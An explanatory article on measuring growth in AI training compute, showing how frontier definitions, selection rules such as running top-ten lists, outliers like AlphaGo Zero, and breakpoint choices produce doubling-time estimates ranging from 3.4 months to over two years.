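# How frontier definitions and breakpoint choices shape estimates of AI input growth

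## What does it mean to say that AI inputs are growing faster?

Modern artificial intelligence systems learn from examples by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Accounts of progress in the field usually name three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this division, as does OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later papers cite as *AI and Compute*. Amodei and Hernandez measured compute because it is far easier to count than algorithms or data. Companies buy compute, so their spending on training runs, data centres and chips is another way to track its growth.

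Few people dispute that AI inputs have grown enormously since 2010, but analysts disagree about how fast they have grown and whether that growth has sped up. Published doubling times for training compute since 2012 range from 3.4 months (2012 to 2018) to more than two years (2018 to 2020). Much of that spread comes from differences in what each analyst counted and over which years.

### Training compute and the final run

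Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed.) According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, the largest training run known in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

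Some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its data documentation, counts two, so the same run can be reported with half as many FLOP. Epoch AI also counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 16-bit operations faster. Some of the historical growth in FLOP therefore comes from a switch to lower-precision arithmetic.

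Most datasets count only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers usually train many versions first to choose details such as the number of layers, but they rarely report how much compute those trials used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) leaves the trials out for this reason. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends the same and adds that anyone reproducing a model needs only its final version. Pre-training on a large general dataset and later fine-tuning on a smaller one both count.

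According to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final runs account for a minority of research and development (R&D) compute spending, so the omission is substantial. A company could double its experiments without changing its training compute as the datasets define it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tracks OpenAI's total compute for experiments and training from 2018 to 2025 and finds roughly exponential growth there too, but that total and training compute need not grow at the same rate.

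### How outsiders estimate an undisclosed figure

Developers often do not publish their training compute, and analysts then have two main ways to work it out.

They can count operations. A neural network handles each training example in a forward pass, which produces an answer, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the whole cycle costs three forward passes. For an ordinary language model a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two times three gives the rule of thumb:

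training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens, which makes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers can also estimate training compute from the hardware: number of chips × training time × peak chip speed × utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for the same model, on chips with a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the fields of its database, uses 40% utilisation to get 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within a tenth of the operation count.

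Utilisation is the weak point of these estimates. Epoch AI now takes 30–50% as typical for large runs, and OpenAI assumed 33% in 2018. Yet according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the Sevilla paper, the team often assumed 10%. Replacing 10% with 33% more than triples an estimate, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can.

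For a handful of models on which Epoch AI could apply both methods, the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three, or only an order of magnitude for systems from before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues used a factor of two as their working error. An error of about a factor of two is therefore a fair assumption for a well-documented model.

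Training compute is known only roughly for many of the models that matter most. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". It labels OpenAI's GPT-4 "Speculative" because the estimate rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the interval around it runs from below 10²⁴ to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute.

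Growth rates are fairly robust to random errors in compute estimates. These errors scatter the points around the trend without tilting it much, and their effect shrinks as the series gets longer. Suppose compute grew 5x a year, and an analyst draws a line from the first model to the last but overestimates the last model's compute by a factor of two. The estimated growth rate is 5.7x a year if the models are five years apart, and 7.1x if they are two years apart. Errors that run in one direction for all the recent models, such as those from a utilisation figure that is too high, do not average out.

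### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Training compute in Sevilla's data runs from about 10⁴ FLOP in the 1950s to about 10²⁴ in 2022. On an ordinary chart, the few largest recent models would squash everything earlier flat against the axis, and a fitted line would follow those few and ignore the rest. Analysts therefore fit the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (year)

Here a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. The logarithm also suits the errors, because an estimate that is double the trend value is as far from the line as one that is half of it.

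The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year. The growth factor is 10 to the power b. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor). For 5x a year, Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models, that is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months, and b is log₁₀ 5, about 0.7. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard, prints the rate in all three units. Going the other way, a doubling time of 3.4 months means 12 / 3.4 = 3.53 doublings a year, and 2 to the power 3.53 is about 11.5. (OpenAI rounded this to "roughly a factor of 10".)

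| Growth factor | Doubling time | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5x a year | 3.4 months | 1.06 OOM a year |
| 5x a year | 5.2 months | 0.70 OOM a year |
| 4x a year | 6 months | 0.60 OOM a year |
| 2.3x a year | 10 months | 0.36 OOM a year |
| 1.4x a year | 24 months | 0.15 OOM a year |

Annual growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year are equivalent units, but the same difference can look large in one and small in another, which causes trouble when people compare studies. If a doubling time lengthens from 5 months to 6, annual growth falls from 5.3x to 4x, but a change from 23 months to 24 lowers it only from 1.44x to 1.41x. Rounding also hides differences, since "0.7 OOM a year" covers everything from about 4.5x to 5.6x. Modest differences in annual growth also compound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest models of 2030 could use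 roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's if growth of 5x a year continues. At 4x a year, the increase over the same five years would be about 1,000 times.

### A higher level is not a higher slope

Growth is defined by the slope b, so AI inputs are growing faster only when b increases. Two other things look like a speed-up but don't increase b.

One is growth in the yearly increase. Anything that quadruples every year adds more each year than it added the year before, and the headlines about it will get bigger, but its growth factor is still 4x. The other is a one-off rise in the level, and this is much harder to spot. Take three imaginary series for the largest training run, in arbitrary units:

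| Year | Steady 4x | One-off jump, then 4x again | 6x from year 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 80 | 24 |
| 3 | 64 | 320 | 144 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,280 | 864 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 5,184 |

The middle series jumps once in year 2, perhaps because companies suddenly become willing to pay five times as much for a run, and then goes back to quadrupling each year. In the right-hand series, growth speeds up permanently to 6x a year. The two are almost equal by year 5, and a single straight line through all six points gives similar growth rates, 5.8x a year for the series with the jump and 5.7x for the one with faster growth. But if nothing else changes, by year 10 the faster-growing series is nearly eight times as large as the one that jumped. Analysts who allow a trend to change at some date therefore distinguish a kink, where the slope changes and the line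 stays connected, from a jump, where the level shifts as well.

In real data, level and slope can move in opposite directions. Sevilla and colleagues identified a group of unusually large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, that were two to three orders of magnitude above the existing compute trend. The compute of these large-scale models doubled about every 10 months, compared with about every 6 months for the rest. Someone who looked only at the size of the new models would have concluded that growth had sped up, even though the fitted slope was lower. Sevilla and colleagues caution that the slower growth could be noise, since the main fit included only 16 large-scale models.

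### Epoch AI's database

Most of the evidence on training compute comes from one source, Epoch AI's database. It grew out of the 123 systems that Sevilla and colleagues assembled for their 2022 paper and now holds 3,731 models, but only 1,429 have a figure for training compute. *Inclusion*, the documentation page with the rules for entry, describes coverage as best for language and vision models since 2018 and quite sparse before 2010.

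Growth estimates rarely use everything in the database. Many use the notable models, of which there are 1,128, and the rules for notability have moved. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the 2024 analysis that later work most often starts from, counted a model as notable if it met any of four conditions: a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or significant use. The current rules are these:

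- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed the cost criterion by September 2025, still alongside the old threshold of 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for either change.

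This change can affect the slope because the new criterion, training cost, is itself an input. It admits models because they used a lot of compute, whereas citations, users and benchmark results indicate a model's influence. It also admits almost only recent models. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest runs of the day used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, and that the cost of a single run was much lower, so few earlier models could pass a $1 million test. The higher citation threshold, meanwhile, mostly excludes recent papers, which have had little time to collect citations. Both changes should therefore make the recent end of the notable set more compute-heavy and its fitted slope steeper. The effect may be slight, since many expensive models would have qualified anyway through their users or benchmark results. Still, two analysts who both write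 "notable models" may be using different lists.

The definition of "frontier" has also changed. The 2024 analysis counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. *Records* now counts only the top five, which leaves 138 models.

### Whom to count and where to cut

Estimates of AI input growth depend on which models are counted. The sample might include all notable models, a running top N, only language models, only record-holders, or only the models of a few named companies. A group that starts small and catches up with the leaders will show faster growth than the leaders. Estimates of spending growth also depend on which companies and kinds of expenditure are included.

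They also have to choose the first and last years of the series, and any breakpoint in between at which the trend may change. In the imaginary series with the one-off jump, a line through all six years rises 5.8x a year, but a line that starts in year 2 rises 4x a year.

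## How does the choice of models change the measured growth rate?

The effect of model selection is easiest to see in an imaginary field where the typical model's input grows 4x a year by construction. If a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the inputs gives a different rate, the cause must be the selection rule or chance.

### What goes on the chart

The simplest rule is to keep every notable model. Each model counts equally as one point at its release date, so a year with 60 releases has six times the weight of a year with 10.

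The running maximum is the largest training run known up to each date. Analysts commonly fit a trend either to the record-setting models alone, each at its own release date, or to the current record sampled at regular intervals. *Frontier training compute*, Poleg's online chart based on Epoch AI's data, samples the record monthly, so a record that stands for a year supplies twelve identical points.

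Epoch AI fits its running top-ten trend to every model that was among the ten largest by compute when it was released. Each model counts once, at its own compute and release date, and stays in the data after larger models push it out of the top ten. The first ten models enter whatever their size, so starting the list in the first year of the series includes some small early models, which makes the trend line steeper.

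Fitting a line to the models that entered the top ten can give a different growth rate from fitting one to a top-ten average. The average might cover the ten largest models of each calendar year, with one point per year, or the ten largest to date, including old models, which makes it slow to reflect changes in growth. Suppose one large model comes out each year, 4x the size of the last, until growth rises to 6x. The line through the entrants turns upward at once. The average of the ten largest to date grows only 4.2x in the first year, because nine of the ten yearly steps behind it are still 4x, and its growth takes ten years to reach 6x.

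When model sizes differ this much, the average depends on how it is calculated. If nine models use 1 unit of compute and a tenth uses 100, the ordinary average is 10.9 units, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts back, is 1.6.

Some rules select models by comparing them with others from about the same time. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a z-score for each model, which is how many standard deviations the logarithm of its compute is above the mean for contemporary models (their paper gives the window as 1.5 years in one place and 2 years in another). They fitted a separate line through the "large-scale" models, those with a z-score of at least 0.76. They first picked these models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the selection. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, this threshold selects roughly the top 22% of models.

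In *Scaling AI*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) instead fitted lines through only the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI uses a simpler, fixed cut-off, calling a model "large-scale" if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, whatever its release date.

### More releases raise the maximum

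Suppose the typical model in a field uses 1 unit of compute in year 0, and this amount grows 4x a year. Individual models vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them use between a tenth and ten times as much compute as the typical model that year. Developers release 10 models in year 0, and the number grows steadily to 100 in year 5.

Assume that the models are independent of one another and that their compute is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The growth of the yearly maximum then depends on how far the largest of n random draws tends to lie above the mean. In standard deviations, the expected distance is

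e(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the density of the normal curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. The formula combines the chance that one model lands at x with the chance that the other n − 1 all land below it, and the factor n is needed because any of the models could be the largest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), a blog post, shows how to evaluate the integral numerically. A related post, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected distance from the smallest draw to the largest as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The normal curve is symmetrical, so on average the largest draw lies half that distance above the mean, or 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

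| Year | Releases | Typical model | Gap to the largest (OOM) | Largest model | Growth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.54 | 35 | |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 230 | 6.7x |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 1.97 | 1,500 | 6.3x |
| 3 | 40 | 64 | 2.16 | 9,300 | 6.3x |
| 4 | 63 | 256 | 2.34 | 56,000 | 6.0x |
| 5 | 100 | 1,024 | 2.51 | 330,000 | 5.9x |

Over the five years, the typical model gains 3.01 OOM, and the gap between it and the yearly maximum widens by 0.97 OOM. The yearly maximum therefore grows about 6.2x a year and doubles every 4.5 months, while the typical model doubles every 6 months. The maximum's growth also appears to slow, from 6.7x to 5.9x a year, because each further rise in the number of releases widens the gap by less.

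Averaging the ten largest models of each year makes the distortion worse. In year 0 the ten largest models are the whole field, so their average matches the typical model. In year 5 they are the top tenth, and the average of their logarithms is about 1.73 standard deviations above the field's mean. The measured growth rate is therefore about 8.9x a year, while a line through all the models still rises 4x a year. The z-score rule also avoids this problem, because it selects about the same share of models however many there are.

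The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. With a scatter of 0.5 OOM, the yearly maximum grows 5.0x a year rather than 6.2x. The effect also shrinks because developers buy the same chips and watch one another's results, so 100 releases amount to fewer than 100 independent draws. Budgets and the size of the largest clusters limit the biggest runs, which probably makes the upper tail thinner than a lognormal one and shrinks the effect further. A widening scatter would increase the effect instead. With 100 releases, a rise from 1 to 1.2 OOM raises the expected maximum by a factor of about 3.

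More frequent releases can look like faster growth even without scatter. If developers release one record-breaking model a year, the current record is on average six months behind the trend. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag drops to two weeks. At 4x a year, the shorter lag raises the running maximum by a one-off factor of 1.9, which is easy to mistake for a speed-up in a short series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of benchmark scores, includes a version of the data that avoids the problem by drawing a sloping line from each record to the next instead of holding the old record flat.

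If the number of releases stays constant, so does the gap, and the yearly maximum grows 4x like everything else. Statisticians call this the linear drift model. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) describes it as a distribution that keeps its shape while its mean moves with time. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) finds that once the drift dominates, the average record follows the moving mean, apart from a term that grows more slowly.

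A regular supply of record-breaking training runs is not evidence of a speed-up, because steady growth would also produce one. Without drift, the chance that the nth draw sets a record falls as 1/n. With upward drift, that chance levels off above zero, according to *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010).

### One outlier bends the line both ways

In an example with no scatter, the compute of each year's largest model grows exactly 4x per year, except that in year 3 one developer uses 16 times as much compute as the trend implies.

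| Year | Largest model that year | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,024 (trend: 64) | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

A line through the running maximum rises 9.2x a year from year 0 to year 3, and 1.5x a year from year 3 to year 6. An analyst who put a breakpoint at year 3 would report a sharp slowdown even though only one model was unusual. A line through all seven years rises 4.2x a year, which is close to the true rate. An outlier therefore distorts the estimated growth rate most when an analyst splits the series there, or when the series begins or ends there. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017, is a real outlier of this kind.

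The outlier affects the running top ten less, because it takes only one of ten places and later models can still enter below it. But it still pulls on the fitted line, because it remains one of the points.

Lohn's rule is more sensitive to outliers, because one model sets the minimum size for all later ones. In year 4 of the example, the minimum would be 6.4 units without the outlier but is 102 with it, so the smaller models of that year drop out of the sample. Keeping only the large models raises the trend just after the outlier and flattens it from then on.

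An outlier also changes the z-scores of the other models in its group. Adding one model three standard deviations above the mean to a group of 19 ordinary ones raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which nearly doubles the compute a model needs for a z-score of 0.76. Models that previously counted as large-scale may then fall below the threshold.

### Small models flatten the line through the whole field

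Suppose a database holds ten models a year whose compute grows 4x annually. From year 3, its compilers also add ten small models a year, each with a hundredth of the compute of that year's typical model. A trend line fitted to all the models from year 0 to year 5 now rises only 2.2x a year, even though the original models' compute still grows 4x a year and the running maximum does not change.

The effect of adding models thus depends on where they come from. In the release-count example, the 90 additional models in year 5 resembled the rest of the field, so they raised the maximum but did not change the line fitted to all models. If they had come from small laboratories with a hundredth of the compute, they would have pulled that line down and barely changed the maximum. A growing number of database entries is consistent with either case, and some of the growth may only reflect a more thorough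 search.

The dates of the added models also matter. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding small models in equal proportion across every period would lower the trend line without changing its slope. For the decades before 2010, they expected a larger sample to make growth look slightly slower, because obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones. For recent years, they expected a larger sample to make growth look faster, because in their data the compute of ordinary models was doubling faster than that of the largest models.

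Delays in data collection can make recent growth look too fast. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add less prominent ones. Prominent releases are usually large, so the database probably has too few small models from the latest months, which makes the line through all models steeper than it will be once Epoch adds the missing ones.

A fixed compute threshold removes small models but introduces a different distortion in the estimated growth rate. Suppose the typical model starts at a hundredth of the threshold and grows 4x a year, with a scatter of 1 OOM and a constant number of releases per year. At the start, only 2.3% of models pass, and their average compute is about 2.4 times the threshold. After 3.3 years, the typical model has reached the threshold, and the average of those that pass is 6.3 times the threshold. After another 3.3 years,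 that average is about 114 times the threshold. The compute of models above the threshold therefore grows 1.3x a year in the first period and 2.4x a year in the second. Both rates are below the true 4x, and the apparent acceleration is caused by the threshold.

### Latecomers grow fast until they catch up

Suppose a field's frontier starts at 256 units and grows 4x a year, while a young subfield starts at 1 unit and grows 16x a year. The subfield reaches the frontier in year 4, at 65,536 units. From then on, its largest models are the frontier and grow 4x a year.

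A line through the subfield's largest models from year 0 to year 6 rises 10.8x a year. The subfield did grow about that fast, but the line is a poor forecast because developers can catch up to the frontier only once. Extending it for three more years predicts 1,250-fold growth, whereas growth at the frontier's pace would be 64-fold. A breakpoint in year 4 would fix the forecast, but the resulting drop from 16x to 4x a year is a slowdown in the subfield alone, since the field as a whole did not slow.

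Language models followed this path. They began well below the frontier, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest of them caught up around mid-2020. The same can happen with a company that enters late or a country that starts behind.

When a sample covers only part of the field, the measured growth rate depends on whether the analyst ranks or filters first. Ranking the whole field and then keeping only the subfield's models leaves out the subfield's early years, when none of its models was large enough to make the list, and gives a slope near 4x. Ranking within the subfield keeps those years and gives the faster rate. When Epoch AI compared China with the rest of the world, it ranked each region's models separately, kept each region's rolling top ten, and then filtered for language and multimodal models. This order is sensible for studying how quickly one region is catching up, but the early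 growth rates include the catching-up.

### Record, leading group or whole field

The running maximum shows how fast the largest single training run is growing. It suits questions about how much money, hardware and electricity one developer will commit to a run, and it requires data on only the few largest models. But the result then depends on a handful of models. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate them. They think the records reflect expensive pushes for state-of-the-art results more than the general trend in compute. Keeping every model near the record, as Lohn did, gives more data points and still focuses on the largest models, but Epoch AI considers Lohn's definition more sensitive to outliers than its own.

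The running top N is the usual choice for measuring the pace of the leading group. Its minimum size for inclusion rises with the field, and no single model controls it. Epoch AI replaced the z-score rule with the top ten in 2024 because the new rule was simpler, reacted less to outliers and low-compute models, and matched its staff's intuition about which models were at the frontier. A smaller N stays closer to the record but leaves fewer models, so each outlier has more influence. Readers need to know which N an analysis used, since even Epoch AI's has varied. Its main data page used five in January 2025 and ten by July 2026, although *Records* gives five.

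The average of each year's ten largest models also describes the leading group, and its advantage over any running list is that it can fall. If every developer halved its training budget for a year, the yearly average would drop, but hardly any models would enter a running top ten, and its chart would show little except a gap. The yearly average is only reliable when far more than ten models come out every year and the number is fairly stable.

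Analysts who want to measure the whole field fit a line through all notable models. This gives the largest sample and makes the estimate least sensitive to any single outlier. But notable models are also a selected group, and Lohn notes that testing the trend for all models would require a dataset that represents all of them.

The z-score rule is a middle option between fitting the whole field and fitting only the leading group. Sevilla and colleagues used it because they suspected that the largest models were following a separate trend, and a single line would have combined that trend with the rest of the field's. The rule is less reliable at the ends of the series. The newest models can be compared only with older ones. If compute grows 4x a year and the window is 1.5 years on either side, those older models are on average 0.45 OOM smaller, so mid-sized recent models can qualify as large-scale.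 The earliest models are compared with later, larger ones, so only the biggest qualify. Both effects lower the measured growth rate.

A fixed threshold is better suited to counting models than to measuring growth rates. The number of models above 10²³ FLOP in each year shows how common training at that scale has become, and the distortion of the slope doesn't affect this count.

Comparing the rules also helps interpret an apparent speed-up. If the maximum speeds up while the line through all models keeps its slope, more releases or wider scatter may be enough to explain the change. If only the line through all models steepens, the database may be missing recent small models. If both steepen by a similar amount, neither explanation is enough alone, and a real rise in the growth factor is more likely.

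## How did one decade yield doubling times from 3.4 months to more than two years?

OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months. In 2021 a critic argued that the largest training runs had almost stopped growing, and put the doubling time at more than two years. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated 5.7 months for the whole period since 2012. All three estimated compute from published papers in much the same way, and two Go-playing programs from 2017 account for much of their disagreement.

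### Fifteen selected systems

In May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. At the pace of Moore's law, which has the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, it would have grown only 7-fold. The post originally gave slightly different numbers. A day later, the research group AI Impacts quoted it in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) as giving doubling times of 3.5 months for compute and 18 months for Moore's law.

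The trend line ran through 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its more general successor AlphaZero in late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were "relatively well known", used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. Whether there was enough information is a matter of fact, but the post sets no threshold for the other two conditions, which are matters of judgement.

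The rule also doesn't select only the largest runs, although the headline was about them. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) described the result as the growth of the largest experiment in each year. But the line is a best fit through all 15 systems, some of them far below the record. By OpenAI's estimates, DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about one two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used a year or so earlier.

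In an appendix, Amodei and Hernandez listed six influential results that they considered modest in compute and left out of the fit. One was a 2014 machine translation paper that used about 670 times as much compute as DQN, which they included in the fit. Another was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, compared with 79 for a translation system from the year before.

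These omissions probably changed the slope little. Five of the six results date from 2013 and 2014, so including them would have lowered the early end of the line and made it steeper. The sixth, the Transformer, would have lowered the late end and made the line flatter. Keeping DQN, a very low point near the start, did steepen the line.

The end of the series mattered more. Growth of 300,000-fold is about 18 doublings, and AlphaGo Zero came out 61 months after AlexNet, so these two systems alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months. The translation system that used 79 petaflop/s-days came out in September 2016, four years after AlexNet, and the growth in compute between them also implies a short doubling time, about 3.5 months. But that estimate includes a guessed multiplier of about 32, which OpenAI applied because the production model had trained on far more data than the version in the paper.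 Without the multiplier, the doubling time would be about 5.5 months.

### The record that hardly moved

In an April 2021 reply, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's series and argued that growth had stalled, according to Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020 and the most compute-intensive model of that year, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017. Over those 31 months, a doubling time of 3.4 months would have produced more than 500-fold growth.

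Sevilla and colleagues list Lyzhov's finding as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Taken at face value, growth of 1.5x in 31 months means a doubling time of more than four years.

Lyzhov's comparison is strong evidence against OpenAI's trend as a forecast. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez cautioned against being confident that the trend would end in the short term, but it did not continue for the largest runs. The comparison is weak evidence of the new growth rate, though, because it starts from an extremely high outlier, which makes later growth look slower.

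AlphaGo Zero looks like even more of an outlier in cost than in compute. Sevilla and colleagues collected outside estimates of about $35 million for training it and $4.6 million for training GPT-3. They treat these estimates, which come from different people, as rough. If they are roughly right, GPT-3 used slightly more compute at about an eighth of the cost.

### Records with and without the Go programs

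AlphaGo Zero had an unusually large predecessor, AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind released in January 2017. To see how much the two programs mattered, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022, with and without them. In their text, they wrote that the doubling time was about one year with the two programs and similar to the 2010–2015 rate without them. Their table has different numbers:

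| Record-setting models | Number of models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 0.81 |
| 2016–2022, with the two Go programs | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| 2016–2022, without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The table is more reliable because its doubling time of 8.5 months matches the slope printed beside it, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A one-year doubling time would need a slope of 0.3. On these figures, removing the programs mostly reduces the uncertainty and shortens the doubling time by only about a month. With the programs, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. The interval without them contains a misprint, because its upper end of 7.1 months is below its median of 7.6.

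Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increases the sample from seven models to nine, because four later models that fell short of their record become record-setters. An outlier in a list of records therefore adds its own point and also keeps later models off the list, which supports Sevilla and colleagues' warning against fitting trends to records.

Because they are outliers, the programs steepen a line that ends with them, such as OpenAI's, and flatten one that starts near them. They hardly affect a single line fitted to a long series. When Epoch AI fitted one to its running top ten from 2010 to May 2024, growth was 5.3x a year with or without them. When it allowed the slope to change around 2018, growth after the break was 4.2x a year without them (doubling about every 5.8 months) and 3.3x with them (about every 7 months).

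Epoch AI left DeepMind's game-playing systems out of its preferred fit, arguing that they are not typical of modern machine learning because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them when forecasting the compute of language models, but a weaker one when estimating how much compute a company has been willing to commit to a single project, because DeepMind did use that compute.

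### Two fast halves and a slower whole

Sevilla and colleagues also tried to reconcile their 5.7-month doubling time with OpenAI's 3.4 months. They fitted one line to the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017 (their text misdates AlphaZero to 2018), and another to the later data. They did this for all models, for the large-scale models described earlier, and for the remaining "regular-scale" models. To get the 95% intervals shown in brackets, they refitted each line to 1,000 resampled versions of the data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

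| Period | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models (from September 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 months (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 months (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 months (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 months (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 months (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 months (7.8–27.2) |

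Over the period OpenAI studied, a sample of 31 models gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI found with 15 models. Doubling the sample made little difference, so most of the gap between the 3.4-month and 5.7-month estimates comes from the four extra years of data.

The extra years lengthen the doubling time in an odd way, however. Compute doubled every 3.7 months before the cut and every 4.5 months after it, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period, although one would expect the combined rate to lie between the other two.

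The fitted level drops at the breakpoint. The line for the first period reaches about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, while the line for the second period starts that month at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 times lower. A single line through both periods cannot drop partway, so it has a gentler slope.

Comparing the midpoints of the two lines gives the size of the effect. The first line's midpoint is about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the second's, 4.7 years later, is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a 700-fold rise, or about 4x a year, for a doubling time of 6 months. A line through all the models mostly follows this rise, because the two groups of models are far apart in time. Had the second line started where the first one ended, the second midpoint would have been 20 times higher and the doubling time between midpoints about 4.1 months, which is between the doubling times of the two halves, as expected.

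Part of the drop comes from the sample, since the first period ends with a cluster of very large runs, including the Go programs, while the second begins with many ordinary models. Removing the large-scale models reduces the drop from 20-fold to about 5-fold. The regular-scale models still show the same pattern, with shorter doubling times in each half (4.5 and 4.2 months) than over the whole period (5.7 months). The rest of the drop may be noise, because the lines fitted to the two halves explain less than half of the variation in compute.

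Sevilla and colleagues wrote that either using a longer period or separating out the large-scale models is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's result. Their table supports the first claim better than the second. For OpenAI's years, removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes only about half the gap in growth rate to their 5.7-month estimate. The interval around 4.5 months includes both 5.7 and OpenAI's 3.4.

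### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of these numbers. In one, there is a single trend, with compute doubling about every 4 months until the end of 2017 and about every 5 months afterwards. In the other, a group of large-scale models split off from the main trend in late 2015, and OpenAI's line was steep because it mixed the two groups. In this reading, the regular-scale models kept much the same pace throughout.

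Sevilla and colleagues favoured two trends because the single trend had failed after 2017, as Lyzhov found, and a separate, slower large-scale trend fitted the later models better. They also thought that a sharp change in funding explained the large models, since companies had become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends implied. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because they defined the large-scale group in 2022, when they already knew how large the models of 2018 to 2021 were, so the good fit was not a successful prediction.

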